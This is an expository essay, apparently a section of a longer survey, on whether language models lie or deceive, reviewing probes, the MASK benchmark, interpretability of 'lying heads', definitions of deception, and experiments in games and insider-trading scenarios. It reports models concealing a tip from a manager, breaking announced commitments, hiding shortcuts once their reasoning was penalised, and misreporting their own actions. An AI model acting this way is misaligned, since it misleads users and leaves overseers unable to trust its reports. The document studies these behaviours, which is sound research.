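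Training on more negations might fix this failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann have a more general objection. Researchers can only label sentences whose truth is settled, and settled truths have other things in common, such as being commonly believed and appearing in textbooks. A probe that detected whether a sentence is commonly believed would score very well on such sentences. Used as a lie detector, it would miss a model that repeated a popular misconception while representing it as false.

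The sentences in these collections also differ from the ones that matter most, which are generated by a model. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) trained and tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on model-generated answers to trivia questions. The classifier was too inaccurate to be useful for checking a model's facts in practice.

### Newer evidence from inside the model

The best recent evidence for internal beliefs comes from Mendozza and Søgaard's *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026), which tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Large models met the accuracy condition well. They also met the use condition, because pushing activations along the direction a probe had found reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied material found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that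 models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays.

The result on use answers the worry that the model might ignore the information a probe finds. Moderate coherence is a greater problem for detecting lies, because a model must represent a particular sentence as false to lie, and this is hard to establish if rephrasing the sentence can change the probe's output.

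Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested truth probes on three small open models with 97 questions. Each question had an honest answer, a false answer and a misleading answer that was not false. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, for example, these were that they are herbivores, that they are carnivores, and that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Given only the answers, the probes classified 79% to 84% of the false ones as false, but also 47% to 57% of the misleading ones. Given each answer after its question, they classified more of the misleading answers as false (64% to 82%) and fewer of the honest ones.

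Berger mainly concludes that lie detectors miss many cases of deception without lying, and that training probes on dialogue can help. But it is unclear what the probes detect. The sentence about African predators is not false, so a probe for truth should not flag it, with or without the question. For one model, Mistral, the dialogue probe flagged the misleading answers more often than the false ones, so it may have been responding to something like a bad answer to the question. That could help catch deception, but it makes a probe's flag weaker evidence that the model represents a sentence as false.

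Even when a probe recovers what a model represents, a mismatch with the model's output is not necessarily a lie. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models played games with hidden information, including a version of poker. Probes showed that the models had fairly accurate internal estimates of what was hidden, but their stated beliefs did not faithfully reflect those estimates. The information may simply not reach the part of the computation that produces the report.

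### Beliefs that change during a conversation

If a model held a belief for only one sentence, that belief would be a poor basis for calling its next sentence a lie. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten numbers, or one of ten named things, and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, which item it had chosen. The stated choice changed at least once in nearly every game. In the number game, GPT-4o's stated choice changed in 43% of turns, even though its yes-or-no answers never contradicted one another.

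These models had no private place to write down their choice, and the problem went away when the researchers included the chosen item in the text. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about facts such as the capital of France, which a model learns in training. But it does show that a model can output "I have picked a number" without having picked one. That sentence is misleading, but it is not a lie about which number the model picked, because there is no chosen number for it to contradict.

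Evidence about factual beliefs is mixed. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions were less likely to go along with a belief a user expressed. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) found that size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did.

### Putting a model's answers under pressure

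Researchers can also look for knowing falsehood without examining a model's internals. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) question a model without pushing it to lie. If it answers consistently, they count its answer as its belief. They then give the model a reason to say something else.

MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be convenient, such as drafting a press statement. Other prompts ask about the claim neutrally three times, and yes-or-no claims get two additional indirect questions. A second language model identifies each response's position on the claim, and a program compares the results. On a sample of 150 examples, 86.4% of the final verdicts matched those based on human labels.

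*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the six forms that the pressure takes. Some prompts concern widely documented facts, and others give the model private information that it has a reason to hide. The rest ask it to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation.

This design separates honesty from accuracy, as the clinic example shows. The clinic did keep its licence.

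| Answer to neutral questions | Answer under pressure | Accurate belief? | MASK's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It kept its licence | It kept its licence | Yes | Honest |
| It kept its licence | It lost its licence | Yes | Lie |
| It lost its licence | It lost its licence | No | Honest |
| It lost its licence | It kept its licence | No | Lie |
| Inconsistent | It lost its licence | No stable belief | Not counted as a lie |

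The fourth row is the case of Sartre's prisoner, who lies by saying something that turns out to be true.

On MASK, the share of examples in which a model lied ranged from 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2). No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples. In the rest, models neither lied nor answered honestly, because they evaded the question or had no stable belief. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates do not describe current ones, but the comparison of sizes may stay useful for longer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Part of the fall in honesty may come from the scoring, because smaller models more often lacked a consistent belief, and MASK does not count a model without one as lying.

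To check MASK's verdicts, the researchers asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its previous answer had been true. Its reports matched those verdicts in 83.6% of the cases MASK had classified as clearly honest or clearly lying. But GPT-4o might have been judging the answer as any reader would, as the models might have been when Asad and colleagues showed them their own answers again.

MASK defines a model's belief as whatever it consistently answers to a neutral question, so a false answer to a neutral question cannot be a lie. The person choosing a doctor asked about the clinic neutrally, so on this definition the model either believed that the clinic had lost its licence or had no belief about it. This seems right for most hallucinations, but the definition would miss a model that had learned in training to give a convenient falsehood every time. Liang and colleagues' shop assistant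 became more like this after training on users' ratings.

### Lying and hallucinating inside a model

If knowing falsehoods differ from errors, something different should happen inside the model. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, looked for such a difference, mainly in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. They compared two rates:

- hallucination rate = 1 − P(true answer), when the model simply gets the question
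- lying rate = 1 − P(true answer), when the prompt asks for a false answer or gives the model a reason to produce one

If a model names the right capital 95% of the time when asked normally and 5% of the time when told to lie, its hallucination rate is 5% and its lying rate is 95%. A lack of information cannot explain the difference.

The researchers then used the logit lens, which shows the word that the model would output if its computation stopped at an intermediate layer. When they told the model to lie about the capital of Australia, "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared before the answer began, at the formatting markers between the user's question and the model's reply, which otherwise carry no content. Huan and colleagues call this rehearsal.

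They also switched off parts of the model to see which ones it used to lie. The markers collected information from the word "Australia" around layer 10 and from the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. The position that produced the answer then read the result around layer 13. Blocking this route disrupted the lie, and disabling the early and middle layers at the markers often made the model give the true answer instead. The markers did not have this role when the model answered truthfully.

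Finally, the researchers searched for the attention heads that contributed most to lying, using questions that the model rarely got wrong by accident. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 heads reduced the lying rate to about the hallucination rate. In one example, they asked for an untruthful answer about who Jeff Bezos is. The unaltered model described him as a line cook from New Orleans, but with its top 20 lying heads switched off, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

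This is strong evidence that the model had the true answer available when it produced the false one, since the researchers did not supply the answer when they switched off the heads. It also goes further than Asad and colleagues, who found no evidence of a deception signal active during writing. But the researchers had asked for most of these lies. The heads may carry out the instruction to give a wrong answer and have no part in falsehoods that a model produces for other reasons. Huan and colleagues report that switching off the heads also reduced deception in longer conversations, which suggests that the heads' role is not limited to one-word answers.

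### When the context changes the belief

Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers can label individual answers as lies with much confidence. A common method, which MASK also uses, is to find out what a model believes in one context and assume that it believes the same in another. If the second context changes the belief, an answer that looks like a lie may be sincere.

Smith and colleagues illustrate this with Google's Gemini. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, it kept calling itself Qwen even after the researchers said it could stop role-playing. When the prompt was a MASK scenario, the same message almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. The researchers think that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, while the MASK prompts only gave it a role to play.

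Gemini might instead have been following its system prompt. Smith and colleagues reject this because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. That is weak evidence, since a message about role-playing obviously applies to a pretence and less obviously to a plain statement of identity. They also observed that implausible identities, such as political figures, did not persist either. This is more persuasive, because a model that was only following instructions should have kept those identities too.

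A model can also treat a prompt as a request for fiction. In one MASK scenario, the system prompt makes the model a secret service agent who knows of a security breach at a facility under the White House, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and level gaze. When asked to guess who would write the prompts in MASK, it often named an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge, however, that asking a model about a scenario's realism may draw its attention to something it had not considered. If Gemini was writing fiction, its false statements were not lies, just as a novelist's are not. Whether playing a deceiver can involve a real intent to deceive is a separate question.

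MASK can also miss lies. In another scenario, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether they know of any rodents. The model answered that they did, but invented the reassuring detail that the rodents stayed out of the sanctuary. MASK counted the answer as honest because it checks only the claim about whether the staff knew. Smith and colleagues accept that such mistakes matter less when researchers compare how often different models lie, which is what Ren and colleagues designed MASK to do.

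The hardest problem is that a model that keeps up a lie will also lie when asked what it believes. Researchers then have to rely on its answers in other contexts, where its beliefs may differ, or on a probe, which they can validate only on lies they have already identified. With people, we can also compare what they say with what they do. For example, we can catch out someone who warns others away from a clinic by finding that they still send their own children there. A chatbot that only produces text offers no such evidence, because its answers are its only actions. Smith and colleagues therefore see more promise in studying models that also carry out tasks.

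### Knowing falsehoods and ordinary errors

The small model that Huan and colleagues studied produced requested falsehoods by a different route from its true answers, and it gave the true answer when they blocked that route. Bender and Inie's claim that nothing in the system fundamentally distinguishes wanted outputs from unwanted ones therefore looks wrong for requested falsehoods. On the lean accounts of belief, the model's behavior is a good case of stating what one represents as false. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness or an understanding of the world can refuse to call what the model represents knowledge, but would still have to accept that the falsehood did not come from ignorance.

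Bender and Inie's argument is stronger for ordinary hallucinations. Probes have done poorly on sentences that models generate themselves, and a false answer to a neutral question is often the best answer the model has. Models that selectively decline to answer show that some hallucinations come with signs of doubt, but a speaker can doubt a claim without representing it as false.

The sentence about the clinic could be either kind of falsehood. If the model only filled a gap with a likely month, it had no contrary belief. But suppose it had searched the licensing register, found a valid licence, and reported the entry correctly in every other context. If it still told the user that the clinic had lost its licence, it would be much closer to the rival than to the neighbour. An investigator would need the record of the search and access to the model to tell these cases apart.

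## Whether a model misleads on purpose

A language model, like an actor on stage, could produce a sentence that it represents as false without misleading anyone on purpose. It would mislead on purpose only if it produced the sentence because of what the reader will come to believe. In the five-step argument, premise 2 is that human authors make this kind of choice, and premise 4 is that models do not. To test premise 4, researchers first have to define misleading on purpose for a system that may have no mind. They have proposed definitions based on behaviour, on causes, on simplified versions of belief and desire, and on the mechanism that selects the output.

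### Deception as a pattern of behaviour

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) say in *AI Deception* that a system deceives when it systematically produces false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than truth. Their definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals, because it is hard to tell whether AI systems have them and because the harm to users is the same either way. A later survey with the same main title (2025) uses a similar definition but requires that the outcome benefit the system.

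Park and colleagues give the example of CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy and tried to make honest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced. CICERO had already planned the betrayal when it made the promise, so a later change of plan doesn't explain it.

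Definitions of this kind have trouble excluding honest mistakes. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, imagines a model that has learned from internet forums the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists. When a user asks about the emoji, the model answers that it exists and links to a forum post as proof. If training rewarded the model for convincing users, the user's false belief serves the model's goal, even though the model has only passed on what it represents as true.

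Thormann uses this example against two later behavioural definitions, but it also creates a difficulty for Park and colleagues, who do not count hallucinations as deception. If raters regularly reward confident wrong answers because they believe them, the raters' false beliefs are a means to the reward, and many ordinary hallucinations start to fit Park and colleagues' definition.

### Deception as a cause of what the system does

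*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a game to illustrate a stricter definition that Ward and colleagues proposed the same year. A defender is usually strong but sometimes weak, and an attacker sees only whether the defender holds its position or retreats. The defender does best by always holding its position, because the attacker then assumes it is strong and stays away.

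To find out what the defender intends, we suppose that the attacker will stay away whatever happens. The defender would then switch to the honest policy of retreating when weak, so it must have held its position in order to influence the attacker's decision. A weak defender deceives the attacker because it intentionally makes the attacker believe it is strong, which it does not believe itself. This approach defines belief and intention entirely by how a system behaves when circumstances change, so researchers can apply it without examining the system's internal workings.

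### Deception with simplified beliefs and desires

Thormann defines two simplified states, g-belief and g-desire. Together they cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true. They must also combine flexibly, so that changing either one can change the behaviour. A thermostat meets this definition because it responds to both the temperature it measures and the temperature someone has set. Tables don't meet it, and neither does an animal that always gives the same call when it sees a predator.

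On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone if its behaviour causes them to believe something false and four further things hold:

- The system g-believes that the claim is false.
- It g-desires that the other party believe the claim.
- It g-believes that its behaviour will have this effect.
- These states cause the behaviour in their usual way.

The model in the emoji example does not meet the first of these conditions. A thermostat cannot deceive anyone either, because it has no g-beliefs about what others believe. The definition also excludes an opossum that plays dead by reflex. Fallis's definition of disinformation has no such exclusion, so it covers animals' false alarm calls.

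### Deception as a mechanism

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) starts with a program that tosses two coins. One coin determines whether the program prints that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it prints that it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of runs, the program prints that it will trade and will not admit it. Nothing selected the second statement for its effect on the user, although the two statements together look like a plan to deceive.

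Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting information that the system has, with the intent to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective, which can come from someone else. To find a mechanism for deceit in a model, researchers have to show that the model favours the false answer before sampling picks a token, and does so because the answer would mislead the recipient.

### The clinic under the four definitions

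Suppose either that a general chatbot wrote the sentence about the clinic by filling a gap with a likely month, or that the rival runs the chatbot and trained it to increase the rival's bookings. In the second case, training made the sentence common because readers who believed it booked with the rival.

| Definition | Gap filled with a likely month | Trained to increase bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: behaviour | No, unless training regularly rewards such answers because people believe them | Yes |
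| Ward and colleagues: causal intention | No | Yes, if the model would answer truthfully when the reader's choice of clinic was already fixed |
| Thormann: g-belief and g-desire | No | Yes, if the model represents the licence as valid and produces the sentence for its effect on the reader's beliefs |
| Shkolnikov: mechanism | No | Yes, if the model has the true information and favours the sentence because it would mislead the reader |

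The definitions largely agree that filling a gap is not deception. They can disagree about the second chatbot if it learned the sentence as a fixed habit and would repeat it even to a reader who had just seen the licence. Park and colleagues would still call this deception, while Thormann would treat it like the opossum's reflex. Experiments can help identify such a habit, because researchers can change what the reader knows or can do and see whether the output changes.

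### Lying when it pays

In 2023 Scheurer and colleagues reported that GPT-4, playing a stock trader in a simulation, traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The prompt did not tell it to lie, but a single scenario could not show whether the model lied selectively. Taylor and Bergen tested this in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (2025), after registering their hypotheses and methods in advance.

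Eight models played simple games in which each player chose A or B. In the main game, Matching Pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The model chose first and sent a message before the other player chose. Nobody mentioned deception. The researchers counted a trial as deceptive if the message named the option the model had not chosen.

They then changed one thing at a time. In one version, the other player had already chosen when the message arrived, so a lie could not affect that choice. In another, every outcome was worth zero points. A third added the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong". The table shows the number of deceptive trials out of 144 for the five models that deceived most in the main game.

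| Model | Main game | Other player has already chosen | No points at stake | Reminder about lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41 | 13 | 10 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 41 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama 3 70b | 71 | 25 | 32 | 58 |

The other three models deceived in at most seven trials of the main game. All eight models are now old, so the counts do not describe current ones. The comparison between the first two columns matters more because it resembles Ward and colleagues' test of fixing the other player's decision. All five models in the table produced far fewer false messages when the messages could not influence anyone.

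Some of the false messages were probably slips. Llama 3 70b sent 25 that could not have had any effect, about a third as many as in the main game. But slips do not explain the pattern in Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best if they both choose A, while B is the safe choice. A model announced A and chose B in 164 trials, and did the reverse in only 8.

Other results fit less well with the idea that the models lie out of calculated self-interest. In a three-round version of Matching Pennies, Claude Opus deceived in 24 of 144 first rounds but only once in the third. A self-interested player has nothing to lose by lying in the last round, because the other player can no longer retaliate. Taylor and Bergen also note that such games and the strategies for them probably appear in the models' training data. The models may have reproduced what players typically do, which can include lying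 when it helps.

### Private plans and public promises

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for planned deception. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, announced to the other players what it would do, and then acted. GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played six games in groups of five, with ten rounds per game. The researchers ran each of 126 set-ups 20 times, which gave about 126,000 observations, each of one model in one round.

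A model broke a commitment if it announced one action and took another. The researchers called this premeditated if the model's private plan already differed from its announcement. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, the players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish while the others order the cheap one. A model that plans to order the expensive dish, announces the cheap one and then orders the expensive one has premeditated its deception.

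When all the players were the same model, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its commitments in the Diner's Dilemma but 15.3% in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude broke none in Weakest Link but 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must accept a loss or everyone loses. In the games with the most broken commitments, more than 90% of the breaches were premeditated. But when GPT-5.2 broke a commitment in the Volunteer's Dilemma, it had planned to do so only 4.5% of the time. It usually announced what it had planned and then did something else, which is more like breaking a sincere promise than lying.

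False announcements could also raise a player's score. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would. When one Llama played with four copies of Claude and announced first, it averaged 0.02 points per round, while the Claude players averaged 2.62.

However, Llama's own false announcements make little sense as attempts to exploit others. In groups made up only of Llama, it broke 98.4% of its commitments by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which gave up the advantage of the expensive order. The study's measure of premeditation does not distinguish this from a swindle, so a high rate shows that the false announcement was planned but not that it was meant to gain anything.

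The prompts probably encouraged planned deception. They included an instruction to maximise the model's outcome, and separate questions about what the model would do and what it would announce, which suggests that the two might differ. Shi and colleagues warn against using the rates as estimates for systems in ordinary use. Still, the models could give the same answer to both questions, and in some games they nearly always did.

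### Inconsistent answers without a clear aim

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for deception that the prompt gave no reason for. They gave 16 models lists of facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" and asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of these contacts. The right answer was yes if the chain was complete and no if a link was missing.

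The Deceptive Intention Score measures whether a model is better at one type of question than the other:

ρ = log √(*L*/*B* × *L*′/*B*′)

*L* is the proportion of right answers for complete chains, and *B* is the proportion for broken ones. *L*′ and *B*′ are the same proportions when the question is reversed to "cannot contact". Using both wordings cancels any general preference for the word "yes". If a model gets 90% of complete chains and 60% of broken ones right in both wordings, then ρ = log 1.5, or about 0.41. A positive score means the model tends to invent missing links, and a negative score means it tends to overlook real ones.

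The Deceptive Behavior Score is the probability that a model gets a long broken chain wrong but then correctly answers a shorter question about the same missing link. Wu and colleagues treat the second answer as the model's belief. They again combine the two wordings, this time by multiplying the probabilities and taking the square root. For chains of ten people, GPT-4.1's probabilities were 0.415 and 0.174, which gives a score of 0.269.

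For most models, both scores rose as the chains got longer, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other (a rank correlation above 0.69). Wu and colleagues accept that neither score alone establishes deception, since a systematic error could also raise the first and a question that was too hard could also raise the second. But they argue that high scores on both are strong evidence of deception.

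But an honest mistake can produce high values on both. Someone who adds up long columns of figures and often forgets to carry will usually get totals that are too low, but will get short columns right. The errors have a consistent direction and disappear on easier questions, yet the person isn't deceiving anyone. Shkolnikov makes a similar objection and adds that nothing in the task shows how the model would benefit from misleading the user. The experiment also never varied what the user knew or might do with the answer, which could have helped show whether the model was trying to mislead.

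Developers' safety tests raise a similar problem. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, explains that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised tasks and at reporting what it had done. Such misreporting is a good reason to delay a release, whatever its cause. But "more deceptive" here describes behaviour, and these two results do not show whether the model gave false reports because of what they would lead readers to believe.

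### Changing what the reader already knows

Shkolnikov's own experiments come closest to testing whether a model aims to mislead. They measured how strongly two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, favoured an answer before sampling. This was necessary because in one test, when the settings allowed a false answer, about one sampled answer in five was false, even when the model favoured the true one.

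The main experiment adapted the insider-trading scenario. A trading system called Alpha has received a tip about a merger, and its manager, Amy, asks whether Alpha received non-public information before the announcement. In one version, Amy knows only what Alpha reports. In the other, she has already seen the message containing the tip, so a false answer can't mislead her. In both versions, Alpha gains nothing extra by concealing the tip.

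Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. If the models had favoured the false answer only out of habit or ignorance, whether Amy knew should have made no difference. The gaps are evidence that the prospect of misleading someone can affect which answer a model favours.

The effect depended heavily on how the question was framed. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones. Part of the effect may also come from repetition of the true answer. The version in which Amy knows about the tip states, shortly before the question, that someone told Alpha about the merger before it was public. This could make a truthful reply more likely regardless of what Amy believes. A follow-up experiment on the wording of Amy's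 beliefs was inconclusive.

Thormann suggests looking inside the model for an intent to deceive. Earlier research found that models' activations carry information about what characters in a story believe. Researchers could check whether a model represents its reader as acquiring a false belief when it finishes a deceptive answer, and whether removing this representation makes the model worse at deceiving. Thormann concludes that the evidence does not yet show that such representations drive deceptive outputs.

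### What written reasoning can show

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and a plan to deceive written there is meaningful evidence of intent. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the model computed its announcement from a prompt that included its private plan. Shkolnikov likewise found that once a secret choice appeared in the text, a model's later answers reliably followed it.

The absence of a stated plan to deceive is much weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues read the reasoning of two models that had given inconsistent answers and found no stated intention to deceive. In one case, Qwen3-235B added a made-up link to a list of true ones and answered wrongly after 3,130 characters of reasoning. It wrote 19,033 characters of reasoning about the shorter follow-up question and answered correctly. The model could have had an aim that its reasoning didn't show, but the first answer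 looks more like careless work that it did properly the second time.

The reasoning a model gives can also be a rationalisation. Park and colleagues describe a model that explained at length why it suspected someone of a crime, although measurements showed that it had chosen the suspect by race. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people explain their responses with plausible theories.

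Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### The model as an actor

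Murray Shanahan and colleagues have argued that a language model plays characters. In Thormann's summary of this view, any beliefs and desires belong to the character, not the model. When Alpha conceals the tip from Amy, the model is continuing a story about a dishonest trader, as a novelist might.

This is a good explanation of many laboratory results. In Shkolnikov's experiments, telling Alpha that its objective was to maximise returns made concealment more likely even when concealment would cost it money. For positively framed questions, the increase for Gemma was 12 points when concealment protected the profits and 3 points when it forfeited them. A system pursuing profit should have become more honest in the second case. The instruction may instead have suggested a familiar type of character, the greedy trader who hides things. (Shkolnikov calls this comparison exploratory, because checks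 on how well the models had registered the payoffs fell below standard.)

But playing a character does not rule out deception. An actor who plays a doctor on stage deceives nobody, because the audience knows it is a play. If the same actor puts on a white coat and gives medical advice in a hospital, the performance is a fraud, because the patients do not know he is acting. The person choosing a doctor in the clinic example has not agreed to read fiction, so a false answer can mislead them even if a character produced it.

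A defender of the role-play view can reply that the fake doctor has real intentions behind the performance, while the model has none behind the character. The reader would then be misled without anyone real intending it. This reply is persuasive if the model only reproduces what such a character typically says, but less so if the model tracks what this particular reader believes and adjusts its answers to keep them misled. In that case, something in the program functions as an intention does in a person, and it is real even if we call it part of a character.

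### Where the aim comes from

Another objection is that the aim belongs to whoever wrote the prompt or trained the model. Taylor and Bergen's games awarded points, and Shi and colleagues told the models to maximise their outcome. Shkolnikov compares such a model to a person reading out a misleading script, who may deceive the listener but takes the strategy from the script.

Shkolnikov tested how much of the strategy the prompt has to supply. One version gave Alpha the objective of preserving its gains and explained that an honest report would forfeit them. Another also told Alpha to attribute the trade to public analysis and leave out the source of the information. The models could have worked out this tactic from the objective, but adding the instruction still increased the preference for concealing the tip by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

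Even when nobody gives a model a deceptive tactic, it could have learned one from its training data, which contains many examples of people lying for gain. Shkolnikov therefore concludes that no existing experiment shows a deceptive objective that originates in the model.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it isn't enough to support premise 4, which is that models don't choose to mislead. A person can choose to mislead for an objective that someone else has set. For example, a salesperson who lies to a customer to meet a manager's sales target still intends to deceive the customer. People also learn how to lie from others. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows for an external objective, and the paper requires a system to have its own objective only for what it calls agency.

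The comparison with a person reading a script fits better when the model merely repeats a false claim that someone has given it than when it selects the claim because this listener can be misled. The experiments with turn order and with Amy's knowledge suggest that models sometimes do something like this, at least in games and role-play. They do not show that models often do so when people ask them ordinary questions.

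### People who use models to deceive

None of these difficulties arises when a person deliberately uses a model to deceive others. Park and colleagues list malicious uses such as fraud and election tampering, the latter through fake news and the impersonation of candidates. If the rival asks a chatbot for twenty posts claiming that the clinic has lost its licence, the rival intends to deceive the people who read them. We can establish this from the request and what the rival knows, without settling anything about the chatbot. The chatbot may have no information that contradicts the claim, in which case it resembles Fallis's innocent press secretary.

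Human intent is still fairly plain if the rival asks for "something that will scare patients away" and the model invents the story about the licence. The rival did not choose the particular falsehood but wanted to frighten readers and did not care whether they had reason to be afraid. Intent is much less plain if the rival asks only for more bookings. The rival may want nothing worse than a successful advertisement, and may not know that the model has given anyone the story about the licence. Any intent to deceive would then have to lie in how the model produced the story. One way to look for it would be to ask the same chatbot about the clinic again, this time as a reader who has already seen the licence.

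## What readers can detect, and whom they blame

People who read about the clinic usually have only the text and perhaps some idea of who or what wrote it. Few can inspect a chatbot's activations or rerun their question under different conditions. An author's intent might still show in the wording or make the text more convincing. If readers learn of that intent, it might also change how they judge the author.

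### Truthful, invented and generated reviews

*I Slept Like a Baby* (Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,200 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Guests wrote 400 truthful reviews, people who had never stayed at the hotels invented 400, and ChatGPT generated 400. The researchers applied existing statistical models to the words of each review to estimate 13 traits of its author, including age, gender, empathy and five dimensions of personality. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the three groups by these traits alone.

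The table shows how often a classifier would correctly rank two randomly chosen reviews, one from each group. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reviews compared | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Human truths and human lies | 68% |
| Human lies and ChatGPT | 93% |
| Human truths and ChatGPT | 97% |

The human liars' reviews were easy to tell apart from ChatGPT's, although both described stays that had never happened, but hard to tell apart from those of real guests, whose intentions were very different. These traits were therefore a much better guide to whether the author was human than to whether the author was lying. They are a coarse measure, and a classifier that used the words themselves might be better at catching human lies. But it might do so by detecting that the author had never seen the hotel rather than that the author intended to deceive.

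Giorgi and colleagues call all the ChatGPT reviews inherently deceptive, because a program cannot have stayed in a hotel. With no truthful generated reviews to compare, they could not separate the effects of deception from those of machine authorship. They report that ChatGPT's reviews were closer to people's deceptive reviews than to their truthful ones on 11 of the 13 traits, and suggest that deceptive text may differ from truthful text whether a person or a program wrote it. Their tables show ChatGPT's reviews closer to the deceptive ones on only nine traits, and some of the differences are tiny.

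*Master of Deceit* (Trinh, Zarin and Rezapour, 2025) compared truthful and deceptive texts from both people and models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). The texts were online reviews and transcribed interviews. The models' deceptive texts were wordier and more formal than people's, with a more sophisticated vocabulary. People's deceptive texts referred more to other people and sounded more like conversation.

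### False stories about COVID-19

In *Synthetic Lies*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared human and generated versions of the same falsehoods. They selected 250 representative items from 12,408 pieces of COVID-19 misinformation that they assumed people had written, and reduced each item to a short instruction. One instruction asked for a news item that cited a research study on how to kill the virus with boiling water. GPT-3 then wrote a news story and an informal post from each instruction.

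Informal expressions were 89% less frequent in the texts GPT-3 generated than in the originals, while emotional words were 39% more frequent and tentative words 52% more frequent. About two-thirds of the generated texts added details, such as a doctor's full name and workplace. GPT-3 is now many generations old, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

Giorgi and colleagues review earlier research which found that human liars often give fewer details than people telling the truth. A reader who relied on that cue would take added details, such as an invented doctor, as a sign of honesty. Journalists' advice to look for credible sources can also mislead readers, because GPT-3's false news stories emphasised the credibility of their sources more often than the human-written originals did.

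The researchers also tested a program that had won a competition for detecting COVID-19 misinformation. It missed 2 of 500 human-written items and 27 of 500 generated ones. Some of these misses may not have been detection errors, because GPT-3 did not always produce the requested falsehood. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the original says that sunshine and hot drinks neutralise the virus, that masks do not work, and that only high-risk groups are in danger. The generated post repeats the third claim but presents the first two as misinformation and recommends masks.

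### Why style is not evidence of intent

A model's style depends on its training, its settings and the instructions it receives. In the COVID-19 experiment, the generated posts scored 31% lower than the originals on a measure of spontaneous, unguarded language, while the generated news stories did not differ significantly from the originals. The same model produced the posts and the stories from the same underlying claims, and only the requested format differed. Giorgi and colleagues found that ChatGPT's reviews became less like human ones when they removed the settings that discourage repetition. That change in style is no reason to think the program had a different aim.

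The differences between human and model text can also disappear with newer models. In a further test, the estimated ages of reviewers were distributed about as closely to those of real guests for GPT-4's reviews as for reviews by human liars. If a lack of human variety were a sign of deceptive intent, GPT-4 would count as more honest than earlier models just because it imitates people better, even though it never stayed at the hotels.

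Style can show at most who or what chose the words. If the rival had a chatbot write the post about the clinic, a perfect detector would label it as generated, but the rival would still be trying to deceive people. The detector would give the same label to a true complaint that an honest patient had used the chatbot to tidy up. Intent is easier to infer from many texts than from one, because many texts can reveal a pattern, such as falsehoods that disappear whenever the reader already knows the truth.

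### Whether readers can recognise generated text

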